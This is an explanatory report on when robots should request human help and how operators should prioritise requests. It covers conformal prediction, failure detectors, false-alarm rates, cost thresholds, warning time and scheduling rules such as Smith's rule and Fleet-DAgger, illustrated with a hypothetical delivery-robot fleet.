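KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the language model proposes. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with a check of whether the action is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the model for use with conformal prediction, which should leave fewer actions to choose from.

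In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) also test the robot's own movements. The control software proposes ten movements, and a world model predicts what the cameras would likely show after each one. A model that handles both images and text then describes these results in words and selects those that fit the instruction. It can also select "none of the above" if all the movements would fail.

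The robot again uses conformal prediction to choose which options to keep. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, such as which of two holes the person means. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm and correct its movement. The signal therefore also determines what kind of help the robot requests. A delivery robot could likewise send simple questions to any operator and send driving failures only to operators who are allowed to drive.

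Yuan and colleagues also found that the model was too confident when all ten movements led to the same result. If it was told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side" and every movement went to the right-hand hole, it would choose that hole, even though the user might be left-handed. They therefore made it list the user's possible intentions before judging the results.

They compared three ways of calling for help and measured the average share of each trial's steps in which a person intervened.

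| Task | Calibrated requests | A person watching | Disagreement in an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The ensemble requested help most often, partly because it treated variation between movements as a problem even when all of them would have worked. The figures understate how much time human monitoring takes, because they leave out time spent watching without intervening. They also understate the time taken by calibrated requests, because each question counted as one step however long the person took to answer.

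A company has to repeat calibration when the robot's behavior changes. After the robot had learned from human corrections, its movements changed, and Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system again. A delivery company would have to do the same after a major software update.

### Predicting failure

A robot can be unsure which of two harmless routes to take, or confident in a route that leads to a dead end. ThriftyDAgger, a method for learning from human corrections, therefore combines uncertainty with an estimate of how likely the task is to fail. According to *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), this estimate comes from a second model, the goal critic, which learns from recorded human and robot attempts to predict from the robot's current situation whether it will reach its goal. A robot that is confident but likely to fail can then ask for help before it does.

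In Hoque and colleagues' method for fleets, the second model predicts the chance that the robot will end up stuck or damaged and need a person to reset it, rather than the chance that it will miss its goal. Both estimates are useful for a delivery robot. Delivering food cold and rolling off the kerb are both failures, but only a robot about to roll off the kerb needs help at once.

Both estimates depend on past examples, so the software cannot learn to predict a kind of failure that is missing from its records. Dangerous failures are ideally rare, so the records may contain few of them. A newer detector by Xu and colleagues (2025), cited in *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025), learns only from successful runs and needs no examples of failure. It probably shares the weakness described above for unfamiliar input, because a new but harmless movement can also look like a failure.

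Karli and colleagues worked with a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model produces each short movement as a string of tokens, which are like the words in a sentence. Their detector measures the uncertainty of every token in four ways, and a small neural network processes these measurements as a sequence to estimate whether the robot needs help at that step. Using the full sequence preserves patterns that an average would hide, such as a short burst of uncertainty as the gripper closes.

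They trained one version on labels for every step, in which an expert had marked the movements that did not advance the task, and another only on whether each whole attempt had succeeded. For comparison, they used conformal prediction with a single entropy score and a threshold set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The first test covered 160 attempts at four toy-kitchen tasks.

| Detector | Correct decisions | Needed requests it made | Requests that were needed |
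|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every step | 89% | 78% | 80% |
| Trained on whole attempts | 76% | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 48% | 82% | 32% |

The conformal threshold met its guarantee, catching 82% of the steps where the robot needed help, but only by requesting help at about two-thirds of all steps. The published scores imply that only about 27% of the steps needed help, so a detector that never requested it would have been right 73% of the time. A guarantee against misses is of little use if the underlying score hardly distinguishes good movements from bad ones.

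In another test, the researchers moved the objects, added unfamiliar ones and checked whether each detector could tell failed attempts from successful ones. These results count whole attempts, so they cannot be compared with the table, which counts single steps. The detector trained on every step was right about 76% of attempts, and the one trained on whole attempts about 81%. The conformal threshold was right about only 45%, and 45% of its alarms were justified. A detector that flagged every attempt would get the same two scores. The threshold's guarantee did not apply because the new attempts differed from those used for calibration. However, a threshold calibrated on whole attempts was right about 74%, so the choice of labels mattered as much as the choice of method.

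In failed attempts, the detector trained on every step also sent its first request for help sooner, after 5.6 steps on average, compared with 7.9 for the one trained on whole attempts. But it sent 0.71 unnecessary requests per successful attempt, compared with 0.12, and about seven requests in each failed attempt. A control room should merge such repeated requests into one. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues had their robots track each object they sighted, so that they sent far fewer reports to the base without making the detector less sensitive.

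*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction for a different purpose, to limit false alarms from a failure detector for two-armed robots. The detector smooths its scores over the last 50 readings, giving the newest the most weight, and takes the highest smoothed score of each run. The threshold comes from normal runs, so that at most a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm. This limit does not guarantee how many real failures the detector catches. The limit also becomes unreliable when lighting changes, parts wear or sensors drift.

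Anyone buying a detector with a "guaranteed error rate" should ask which error the guarantee limits. It limits omissions of the correct action in KnowNo, missed requests in Karli and colleagues' comparison, and false alarms in the two-armed robots.

### Passengers and bystanders

People near the robot can report problems that none of its sensors detect. A passenger may hear the underside of a car scrape, or a wheelchair user may find a parked robot blocking a ramp. Such reports are useful mainly because the person's judgment does not depend on the robot's software.

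A delivery robot has no passenger to call for help, so it needs a help button for passers-by or a phone number they can read from a few metres away. Their report should automatically include the robot's identity, since a caller may not know the street name. Customers can also help by pressing "not received", which signals a possible error if the robot has reported a successful delivery.

Such reports are too unreliable to be the only safeguard. There may be nobody around at night, passers-by may assume somebody else has called, and children will press the button for fun. Pressing the button should therefore bring an operator to the video feed, but should not stop a robot halfway across a road.

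### Matching signals to the delivery robots

A second signal is useful only if it can work when the first one fails. Suppose the first misses 10% of dangerous situations and the second misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% of dangerous situations are missed by both. But if both signals depend on a camera that is covered in mud in 5% of dangerous situations, both miss at least that 5%. The second signal should therefore use a different sensor, a different source of information or a person.

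The table applies this to the delivery robots. The third column describes a robot that is confidently wrong, meaning its software assigns high confidence to a false conclusion and sends no request for help.

| Situation | First signal | What a confidently wrong robot does | Second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding blocks the pavement | The planner finds no safe path | Drives into thin netting that its cameras miss | Bumper contact or a sudden rise in motor load |
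| A plastic sheet covers the ground | More than one action remains after calibration | Treats wet cement beside the sheet as pavement | Wheels turn faster than the robot moves |
| The robot circles a courtyard | No closer to the customer after three minutes | Records progress from a false position | Satellite position disagrees with the distance the wheels have travelled |
| The robot reaches a road | Its sensors cannot confirm that the road is clear | Mistakes the road for a wide pavement | A map rule based on satellite position |
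| The connection fails | The control room receives no messages | Sends normal messages with a frozen picture | The monitoring program finds no change between pictures while the wheels turn |
| The robot touches someone | The bumper switch closes | Drives on because the contact was too light | The person presses the help button |
| The battery runs low | Too little charge to get home | Relies on a gauge that reads too high | Voltage drops sharply on a slope |
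| The robot arrives at a door | The customer does not open the lid in time | Reports a delivery after a stranger takes the food | The customer reports that nothing came |

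## Setting thresholds and warning time

Most signals that call an operator start as a number, such as an estimated chance of failure or the time since a robot last got closer to its destination. The delivery company has to choose the threshold at which that number triggers a help request. If the threshold is too low, operators spend their shifts looking at robots that were fine, and if it is too high, robots fail in ways an operator could have prevented. The right value depends on how much time a request takes, how serious a failure would be, and whether help can arrive in time.

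### When a request is worth its cost

Suppose a request costs the company $1 in operator time and lost robot time, and a failure costs $50 to retrieve the robot and refund the customer. An operator who answers in time prevents 80% of failures. If a robot has a 10% chance of failing, a request saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $50, or $4, so the robot should ask for help. At a 1% chance, a request would save only 40 cents, so the robot should carry on alone. These figures, like the others for this fleet, are invented.

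The robot should therefore ask when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the robot will fail without help, *a* is the share of failures that help averts, *L* is the loss from a failure and *C* is the cost of a request. With the company's figures, the two sides are equal when *p* is 1/(0.80 × 50), or 2.5%. A robot just above this threshold would succeed without help about 97 times in 100, but it should still request help because a failure costs 50 times as much as a request.

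The rule requires a probability of failure, and a detector's raw score is rarely one. Engineers can convert scores to probabilities using past records. If 3% of the robots that scored 0.7 went on to fail, a score of 0.7 means a 3% chance of failure, which is just above the threshold.

The right threshold depends on where the robot is. Where it could roll into traffic, a failure might be 5,000 times as bad as a request for help, and the threshold would drop to 0.025%. Few detectors can distinguish a risk that small from no risk, so the robot would request help almost everywhere near a road. Such a low threshold suggests that the robot needs a way to stay safe without an operator.

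The rule also assumes that unnecessary help does no harm, but operators can cause failures, as they did in Robinson and colleagues' cave run. If *h* is the chance that an operator causes a failure in a robot that would have coped, the robot should ask when

(*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *h*) × *L* > *C*

If *h* is only 1%, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 3.7%. Better operator tools would therefore justify more requests, because each would carry less risk.

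A request also costs more when operators are busy, because it delays other robots. If a long queue raises the cost to $3, the threshold rises to 7.5%. The software on the assembly robots that Sellner and colleagues tested didn't account for this, so it could ask one person for help with several tasks at once and then wait while the person handled them in turn. Sellner and colleagues suggest adding the expected queueing time to the estimate of how long a person would take. They also considered replacing time with a full cost model covering wages, hardware and repairs.

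*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates a similar threshold for a robot that has already failed and must either choose a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person one question first. In the paper's example, acting without asking has a cost of 1 unit if the diagnosis is right and 11 if it is wrong, because the robot then makes a useless repair before the correct one. Asking adds 3 units to the cost of whatever repairs follow. The calculation allows for answers that are wrong or don't help.

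If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks for help, so it should ask. At 80%, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two losses are equal at 59%. If the penalty for asking were 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy was below 82%. At 6 units it should ask only below 24%, and at 10 units it should never ask. These thresholds apply to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that diagnoses badly should ask even about a failure that better software could identify at once.

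*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) uses time instead of money to weigh when to ask for help. Its robots practise tasks repeatedly, and a person can reset the scene after a failure. A success was worth 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds. If a second of the person's time is worth the same as a second of the robot's, asking is worthwhile when a fresh start raises the chance of success by more than 8.8/50, or about 18 percentage points. If the person's time is worth three times as much, the gain has to be more than about 53 points.

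An alternative to calculating a threshold is to train software to decide when a robot should call for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an alert policy for exploring robots that learns from records of past missions and accounts for the current situation. The researchers tested it in simulation and with people supervising a physical robot. Compared with a fixed threshold, it improved exploration, made more progress per alert and reduced the operators' workload. A new delivery company has few records to learn from, so it would probably have to start with the cost rule.

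### Why a good detector can send mostly false alarms

So far, we have mostly assumed that all 80 of the fleet's requests an hour are necessary. Suppose instead that a failure detector checks each robot every 10 seconds and sends the requests. Each robot actually needs help once every two hours of work. The detector catches 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 0.42% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

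Each robot goes through 360 checks an hour, so even this small error rate produces about 1.5 false alarms an hour. Real needs produce 0.475 requests an hour (0.5 × 0.95). Of the roughly two requests each robot makes an hour, only 24% are real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem: when real trouble is rare, a detector has so many chances to raise a false alarm that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

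A better detector might make a tenth as many false alarms and still catch 95% of real needs for help. Raising the existing detector's threshold far enough would cut false alarms by the same amount, but it would miss more real needs. The table gives estimates of how many, assuming the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for robots in trouble and one for the rest.

| Detector for the 40 robots | Real needs caught per hour | Real needs missed per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of requests that are real |
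|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 1 | 60 | 24% |
| Original with a higher threshold | 16.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 73% |
| Better detector | 19 | 1 | 6 | 76% |

With either way of cutting false alarms, operators get a similar number of requests (23 or 25 an hour), and about three-quarters of them are real. But with one of the two, 2.5 more robots an hour get into trouble without anyone knowing. A company will miss these cases if it judges its detector only by the requests it receives.

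With the better detector, one operator would be busy 42% of the time, if false alarms take as long to handle as real requests. The average wait would be 43 seconds, slightly less than the 48 seconds with two operators and the original detector. Improving the detector would therefore let the company have one operator on duty instead of two, though it would still need someone to cover breaks.

Dismissing false alarms faster also reduces operators' workload. With the original detector, requests take about 79 minutes of work per hour if each one takes a minute. If a clear picture of the robot's surroundings let operators dismiss each false alarm in 20 seconds, the total would fall to 39 minutes.

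Another remedy is to require two alarms in a row. If false alarms at successive checks were unrelated, the whole fleet would have only about one false alarm every four hours. In practice, a shadow that confuses the detector is probably still there 10 seconds later, so the gain would be much smaller. A real problem may also disappear from one check to the next, and waiting for a second alarm delays any help from an operator by 10 seconds.

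By the cost rule, even the original detector's requests are worth making. Each request has a 24% chance of being real, so it saves an average of 0.24 × 0.80 × $50, or $9.60, and costs $1. But this assumes that operators respond to the twentieth false alarm of a shift as carefully as to the first.

### How people respond to imperfect alerts

Human-factors researchers distinguish two responses to an alert system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance means taking no action when it is silent. In theory, people should comply less if many alarms are false and rely less if the system misses many problems.

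To test this, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place. They also watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. The safe range changed every 30 seconds. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left the safe range in half of them.

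One group of eight people had no help, and the other groups had a computer voice that announced when the gauge was out of range. The voice was always right for one group and right in 60% of trials for the other two. Its errors were all false alarms in one of those two groups and all misses in the other. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect. The last column of the table gives *d′*, which is higher when people were better at distinguishing real failures from normal readings.

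| Alert system | Errors in 80 trials | Average time to report a failure | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | None | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

People whose system was prone to false alarms did worse than people with no system. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to real alarms, compared with 0.37 seconds for the group whose system missed failures, probably because they checked the gauge before pressing the key. They still reported 93% of the real alarms, so they had not stopped listening. They also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

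False alarms affected reliance too. This group's system never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even in trials without an alarm, they tracked the target less accurately than people with the perfect system, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded people's eye movements as they supervised a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study made people look more at the instruments and less at their other tasks, though the experiment was too small for firm conclusions.

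Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are more harmful than misses. They suggest that people notice false alarms at once, find them annoying, and so lose trust in the whole system. But in the tracking task, the difference between the two groups with imperfect systems was not statistically significant.

The delivery company has reason to expect more trouble from false alarms than the students had, because only 24% of the original fleet detector's alarms were real, compared with 56% (40 of 72) in the experiment. But a delay of a second or two hardly matters when a delivery robot has already stopped. Each group was also small, and 80 trials take only 40 minutes, whereas operators who deal with false alarms for months might learn to dismiss them quickly, or might stop looking properly.

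The finding that misses do less harm is harder to apply to a fleet. When the system missed a failure, the students caught it themselves 95% of the time because the gauge was in front of them. An operator responsible for 40 robots has no comparable chance of spotting the one in trouble. Searching for it is not useful either, because a robot needs help in only about one in 14,000 of the checks where the original detector raises no alarm. A fleet's designer should therefore keep the penalty for misses high when setting the threshold, and reduce false alarms by improving the detector.

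Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, studied people managing four ground robots with the help of advice that was right 60% or 90% of the time and prone to either false alarms or misses. People's attentional control, which is their ability to focus and shift attention when necessary, affected how well they handled several tasks at once, especially the secondary tasks of communicating and watching gauges. Chen (2011), in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, also found that attentional control significantly affected how people interacted with unreliable systems.

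The delivery company could give each operator a personal threshold to adjust for such differences, but this is difficult when operators share the fleet, because any of them might answer a robot's alert. It would be easier to choose a threshold that works for the operators who find interruptions hardest, and to check whether customers' calls go unanswered when alerts are frequent. An average across all operators could hide both the missed calls and the difficulty some operators have with interruptions.

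### Adding up the warning time

Even when a robot is right to ask for help, the request is useless if help comes too late. The time between the request and its effect has six parts: waiting in the queue, connecting to the robot, getting oriented, deciding what to do, sending signals over the link, and carrying out the instruction. The table gives invented times for the simplest kind of request, where the robot needs only an answer.

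| Part | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 48 s | The request waits for one of two operators |
| Connection | 2 s | The control room opens the robot's video |
| Orientation | 15 s | The operator works out where the robot is and what is around it |
| Decision | 8 s | The operator chooses an answer |
| Latency | 0.5 s | The picture and the answer each take 0.25 s to arrive |
| Execution | 4.5 s | The robot checks that the way is still clear and moves off |
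| Total | 78 s | |

A robot travelling at 3 mph (1.34 m/s) would cover about 105 m in that time. Even if an operator were free at once, help would take 30 seconds, or 40 m of travel. If the robot can judge the pavement 10 m ahead, it has about 7.5 seconds of warning and would reach the problem well before help came. But it can stop in less than a metre by braking gently at 1 m/s².

Faster vehicles have the same problem on a larger scale. A car at 30 mph covers about 400 m in 30 seconds, but needs only 4.5 seconds and 30 m to stop with moderate braking. A moving robot must therefore usually stop before help can arrive, and if it has nowhere safe to stop, an operator is unlikely to take over in time.

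Slowing down instead of stopping gains little. The delivery robot has a clear view of 10 m, so it would have to slow to about 0.75 mph to give a free operator 30 seconds. With the average queue, it would have to go even slower.

Most of the total time goes to waiting and understanding the scene, not to latency. It is hard to make operators understand the scene faster by telling them to hurry, because people are slower and make more mistakes just after switching tasks.

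A robot can sometimes avoid stopping by requesting help before it reaches a known difficulty. Nickerson and Skiena point out that a remote driver must start paying attention shortly before a vehicle enters a roundabout to be ready to take control. A delivery robot could send a request 105 m before a crossing where it always needs advice, so that, on average, the answer comes as it arrives. But the scene may change before the robot gets there, and if it sends the request too early, the operator has to watch an uneventful stretch of pavement.

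Average times are also a poor basis for a promised response time. With two operators, the queue model predicts that 5% of requests will wait longer than about three and a half minutes. To answer 95% of requests in time, the company has to allow about four minutes in total. A robot that asked in advance would then have to ask about 320 m before the crossing, which may be before it has turned into the street.

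Warning time also depends on the operator's experience. Sellner and colleagues found that people's speed at a task generally levelled off after 15 to 20 attempts, so their software used a learning curve to predict how long a novice's next attempt would take. Some jobs take much longer to learn. After 14 hours of training, novices controlling the assembly robots were still three times slower than experts. A company that sets its warning times by timing its best operators will underestimate how long new ones need.

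The available warning time also affects when a robot should call for help. A robot stopped behind a parked van on a wide pavement can wait for the van to leave. If 60% of such vans leave within 20 seconds, waiting that long avoids 60% of these requests and delays the rest by 20 seconds. A robot blocking a wheelchair ramp should call for help at once, even if it would probably get free by itself.

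### When people choose the moment

People watching a robot face the same choice between acting early and waiting. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO, novices intervened earlier than more experienced users. Participants often based their decision on how long the robot had been stuck. One waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

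The simulation stopped as soon as a participant set a waypoint. To test whether the interventions helped, the researchers later ran it forward from that point and measured how much area the robot explored. In three of the four tunnels, interventions generally increased the area explored, and those by experienced participants increased it the most. Across all four tunnels, experienced and intermediate participants did significantly better than both the novices and the robot left alone. The novices' interventions made no significant difference overall, and some reduced the area explored.

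In the remaining tunnel, the robot did better when nobody intervened. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already covered instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that mistake.

Experienced participants also directed the robot away from where it had failed, while novices and intermediates often set waypoints that caused detours. In one tunnel, they sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. In the cost rule, such mistakes lower *a*, the share of failures that help averts. If the delivery company's new operators averted 40% of failures instead of 80%, the threshold for asking them for help would double to 5%.

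Operators' confidence is a poor guide to whose help is worth having. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as experienced participants (6.8), while intermediates averaged only 4.2. These ratings cover the 19 of 27 participants who completed the question.

Of the 27 participants, 25 said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred being asked to deciding for themselves when to step in. This preference seemed strongest among novices, and experienced participants were more willing to step in unasked, but the differences between experience levels were not statistically significant. The experiment didn't test how many requests people would tolerate, because the robot never made any.

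Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The robot's behaviour was a recording that ended with the intervention, so participants could not learn from the results of their waypoints.

Allowing only one intervention per run made the participants easy to compare, but it may have exaggerated the disadvantage of intervening early. Participants who helped the robot past a minor obstacle could not correct a wrong turn later, whereas an operator in a control room could do both.

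## Deciding which robot is helped first

The order in which operators take requests matters only when at least two requests are waiting. In the queue model of the delivery fleet, this happens about 24% of the time with two operators and 4% with three. When difficulties are known in advance, scheduling robots to need help at different times can prevent some of these overlaps, as Zanlongo, Abodo and colleagues propose in *Multi-robot scheduling and path-planning for non-overlapping operator attention*. Most of the delivery robots' problems arise without warning, so the company also needs a rule for which request to take first.

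### Three robots and one operator

Operators could take requests in order of arrival, or start with the most urgent, the shortest, or the one where each minute of their time prevents the most loss. The company could also show them the whole list and let them choose.

Suppose robots A, B and C request help in that order, a few seconds apart, and one operator is free. A is stuck behind scaffolding and needs the operator to drive it for 5 minutes. B needs the operator to give it a path, which takes 1 minute. C is blocking a wheelchair ramp and needs 4 minutes of help. The company loses 6 units a minute while C is stopped, and 1 unit a minute for each of A and B, which are on wide pavements. Each robot's losses continue until the operator has finished helping it.

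Suppose robots A, B and C need 5, 1 and 4 minutes of the operator's time, and lose 1, 1 and 6 units per minute until they are moving again. If the operator helps them in order of arrival, A is moving after 5 minutes, B after 6 and C after 10, for a total loss of 5 + 6 + 60 = 71 units. Smith's rule, named after a 1956 scheduling paper, divides each robot's loss rate by the time it needs and starts with the highest result. This gives 1.5 for C, 1 for B and 0.2 for A. Helping them in that order reduces the total loss to 24 + 5 + 10 = 39 units.

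| Rule | Order | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | 71 |
| Shortest job first | B, C, A | 41 |
| Most urgent first | C, then A and B in either order | 39 or 43 |
| Most loss averted per minute (Smith's rule) | C, B, A | 39 |

To see why Smith's rule works, compare two robots that are next to each other in the queue. Helping C before B makes B wait 4 minutes, which costs 4 units. Helping B before C makes C wait only 1 minute, but that costs 6. In general, if robot *i* loses *w* units a minute and needs *t* minutes, it should go before robot *j* when

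*wᵢ* / *tᵢ* > *wⱼ* / *tⱼ*

Swapping any two neighbours that break this condition lowers the total, so the best order contains no such pair.

Helping the most urgent robot first works well in this example, but it ignores how long help takes. If C were waiting alongside a robot that lost 4 units a minute and needed only 1 minute of help, helping C first would lead to a total loss of 44 units, compared with 34 for helping C second.

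When all robots lose at the same rate while waiting, Smith's rule means taking the shortest job first. For one operator with 20 delivery robots, this would cut the average wait from about 146 seconds to 91, but robots that need eight minutes of direct driving would wait 312 seconds on average, more than twice as long as before. The company could prevent very long waits by moving any request to the front once it has waited, say, five minutes.

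### When Smith's rule fails

Smith's rule assumes that the operator knows how long each request will take. If times are uncertain but the operator always finishes one request before starting the next, dividing by the average time still gives the lowest expected loss. But the operator may do better by setting aside a request that proves difficult. For example, restarting a robot's software might take 1 minute nine times out of ten and 41 minutes the tenth time, an average of 5. If another robot's request takes exactly 4 minutes and both robots lose 1 unit a minute, Smith's rule puts the 4-minute request first, for an expected loss of 13 units. Trying the restart for a minute, and leaving it until last if it fails, lowers the expected loss to 10.4 units. This assumes that the operator loses no time switching between robots, which is rarely true.

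Smith's rule can also choose a bad order when a robot has a deadline. Suppose a fourth robot joins A, B and C. It needs 2 minutes of help and loses nothing for the first 6 minutes, but then its battery dies, which adds a loss of 50 units. Smith's rule puts it last because its current loss rate is zero, and the total loss is 89. Helping it first would save the battery but delay the other three, for a total loss of 55. The best order is C, then the robot with the low battery, then B and A, for a total loss of 43. A robot with a deadline should go ahead of others only when it can't safely wait any longer.

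With two operators, Smith's rule only approximately minimizes the total loss. Suppose two robots each lose 1.1 units a minute until helped and need 1 minute of help, while a third loses 2 units a minute and needs 2 minutes. Under the rule, the operators help the two short jobs' robots first, for a total loss of 8.2 units. If one operator instead starts with the long job while the other does the two short ones, the total loss is 7.3 units.

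The best order can change if a robot might recover by itself. Suppose C is blocking the ramp because a van is in its way, and the van may drive off after one minute. If the operator helps B during that minute, C may no longer need help. With an 80% chance that the van leaves, the average loss is 18.6 units if the operator starts with B and 19.8 if the operator starts with C. The two orders are equally good at 50%, and below that, helping C first is better.

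### Scaled Autonomy

The company may not know the losses and times that Smith's rule requires. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the order from an operator's own choices instead. They reasoned that a person can compare four robots well but not twelve, so they recorded which robot people chose to control when they had four, and used those choices to predict which of twelve they would want to control.

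Their method gives each robot a score, *φ*, based only on that robot's situation. The chance that the person chooses robot *i* is

P(*i*) = e^*φᵢ* / Σ e^*φⱼ*

where the sum covers all the robots. If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person chooses the first about 61% of the time and the second 22%. A small neural network learns to produce the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Because a robot's score does not depend on the others, the network can score twelve robots as easily as four. The software then switches the person to the robot with the highest score.

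The baseline was a simpler program that learned to distinguish situations where the person took control from those where they did not. It could misjudge which robots needed help because it treated every robot the person passed over as not needing it, even if the person was busy with a worse case.

The researchers first tested both methods with a simulated operator. The robots had to cross three rooms in a video game while avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. With twelve robots, the new method picked the robot ranked first by the simulated operator's true scores 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the baseline. Random picks would match about 8% of the time.

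Twelve people then managed twelve simulated robots, choosing which robot to help in some trials and letting the software choose in others. The teams did significantly better when the software chose. People also found the robots easier to guide in those trials, rating this 4.5 out of 7 instead of 2.9. The robots learned by imitating their operators, but those retrained on help from the trials where the software chose were not significantly better than those retrained on help from the trials where people chose. In a demonstration with three small wheeled robots, automatic choice also improved the results, but the only operator was one of the researchers.

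Swamy and colleagues note that their method can at best match the judgment of the person whose choices it learns from. If a delivery company trained it on novices who intervene too early, the method would repeat that habit across the fleet. The company should collect choices from experienced operators and check that they would make the same choices with 40 robots as with four.

### Restless bandits

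Another approach calculates the order from how often robots succeed and fail, with and without help. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which robot to help as a "restless bandit" problem. The name comes from a gambler who can play only a few of many slot machines at a time. The machines are restless because they change even when nobody plays them, just as robots can move on or get stuck without an operator.

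In one model, each robot drives through a series of waypoints and is either working or stuck. With seven waypoints, a robot can be in 15 situations, including having finished. Forty robots can therefore be in about 10⁴⁷ combinations of situations, far too many to compare.

The researchers avoid this by considering each robot separately and imagining that it pays a fee for every moment of an operator's time. Help is worth the fee only up to a certain level, called the Whittle index, at which getting help and working alone are equally good. Operators help the robots with the highest indices, as long as these are above zero. For the 40 robots, a computer needs to calculate only 600 indices in advance, and adding another robot does not change the existing ones.

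If every robot were stuck and had nothing left to do after being helped, the index would give the same order as Smith's rule. It is more useful when robots continue their trips afterwards. It can also give priority to a robot that is still working but about to enter a difficult stretch.

The method works only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile where it wasn't before. Dahiya and colleagues prove that this holds when an operator drives a robot past an obstacle that its software could not identify. For faults where the operator has to reset the robot, they give conditions to check. In one example, each reset attempt must have at least a 15% chance of working.

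The index method was tested in simulated cities, without human operators. For up to four robots and two operators, the best possible policy could be calculated, and the index method's cost was at most 1.13 times the optimum. With larger fleets, it beat three alternatives: helping stuck robots at random (which did worst), looking one or two steps ahead, and choosing the robots that would benefit most from immediate help.

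These results depend on knowing the probabilities of success and failure. The model also assumes that operators are identical and that a stuck robot never frees itself. The delivery company could estimate the probabilities from its records, but its robots sometimes do free themselves, so the indices would be too high for some requests.

### Fleet-DAgger

By 2022, Hoque and colleagues had extended the problem to several operators whose help also trains the robots. Their method, Fleet-DAgger, gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends any free operator to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. An operator stays for a minimum time to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. Whenever an operator controls a robot, the software adds the operator's actions to a shared set of examples and retrains all the robots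 on it.

The researchers' own version of the score ranks stuck robots first, then robots whose software is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that operators can spend their time giving examples instead of resetting robots that would soon fail again.

They compared this order with four baselines. One only reset stuck robots, and another assigned priorities at random. The third ranked robots by uncertainty, and the fourth by uncertainty combined with the chance of missing the goal. The main measure was return on human effort, the number of successes per robot divided by the time each operator spent helping.

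The tests used 100 simulated robots, with trained programs standing in for 10 human operators. The new order had the highest return on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the baselines. With only one operator, robots got stuck faster than the operator could reset them. On the two walking tasks, increasing the number of operators from 25 to 50 made little difference.

The researchers also let the trained robots continue without anyone driving them, though operators still reset those that got stuck. The table gives the number of successes.

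| Order used in training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Hand moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertainty | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Uncertainty and goal | – | – | 4,296 |
| Stuck, uncertain, at risk | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

The new order was only slightly better than a random one on the two-legged task, and it was worse than random on the hand task. So an order that uses operators well during training does not always produce the best robots afterwards.

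In a physical test, members of the research team, working two at a time, helped four robot arms push cubes. Helping the robots in the new order worked only slightly better than the baselines. One reason may be that people choose differently between equally good pushes, which makes uncertainty a poor guide to which robot needs help.

### Why a robot's score cannot settle the order

Scaled Autonomy, the Whittle index and Fleet-DAgger all score each robot without considering which others are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show the limits of this approach in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, which studies software agents that work for one person, such as programs that each arrange a purchase for the same manager. An agent that lacks information can search old records or ask the manager.

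If only the manager can supply missing facts, every answer takes the same time, and the agents have no other work, the manager does best by starting with the questions whose delay does the most harm, in line with Smith's rule. But if agents may find answers themselves, no score based on one task alone gives the best order in every case.

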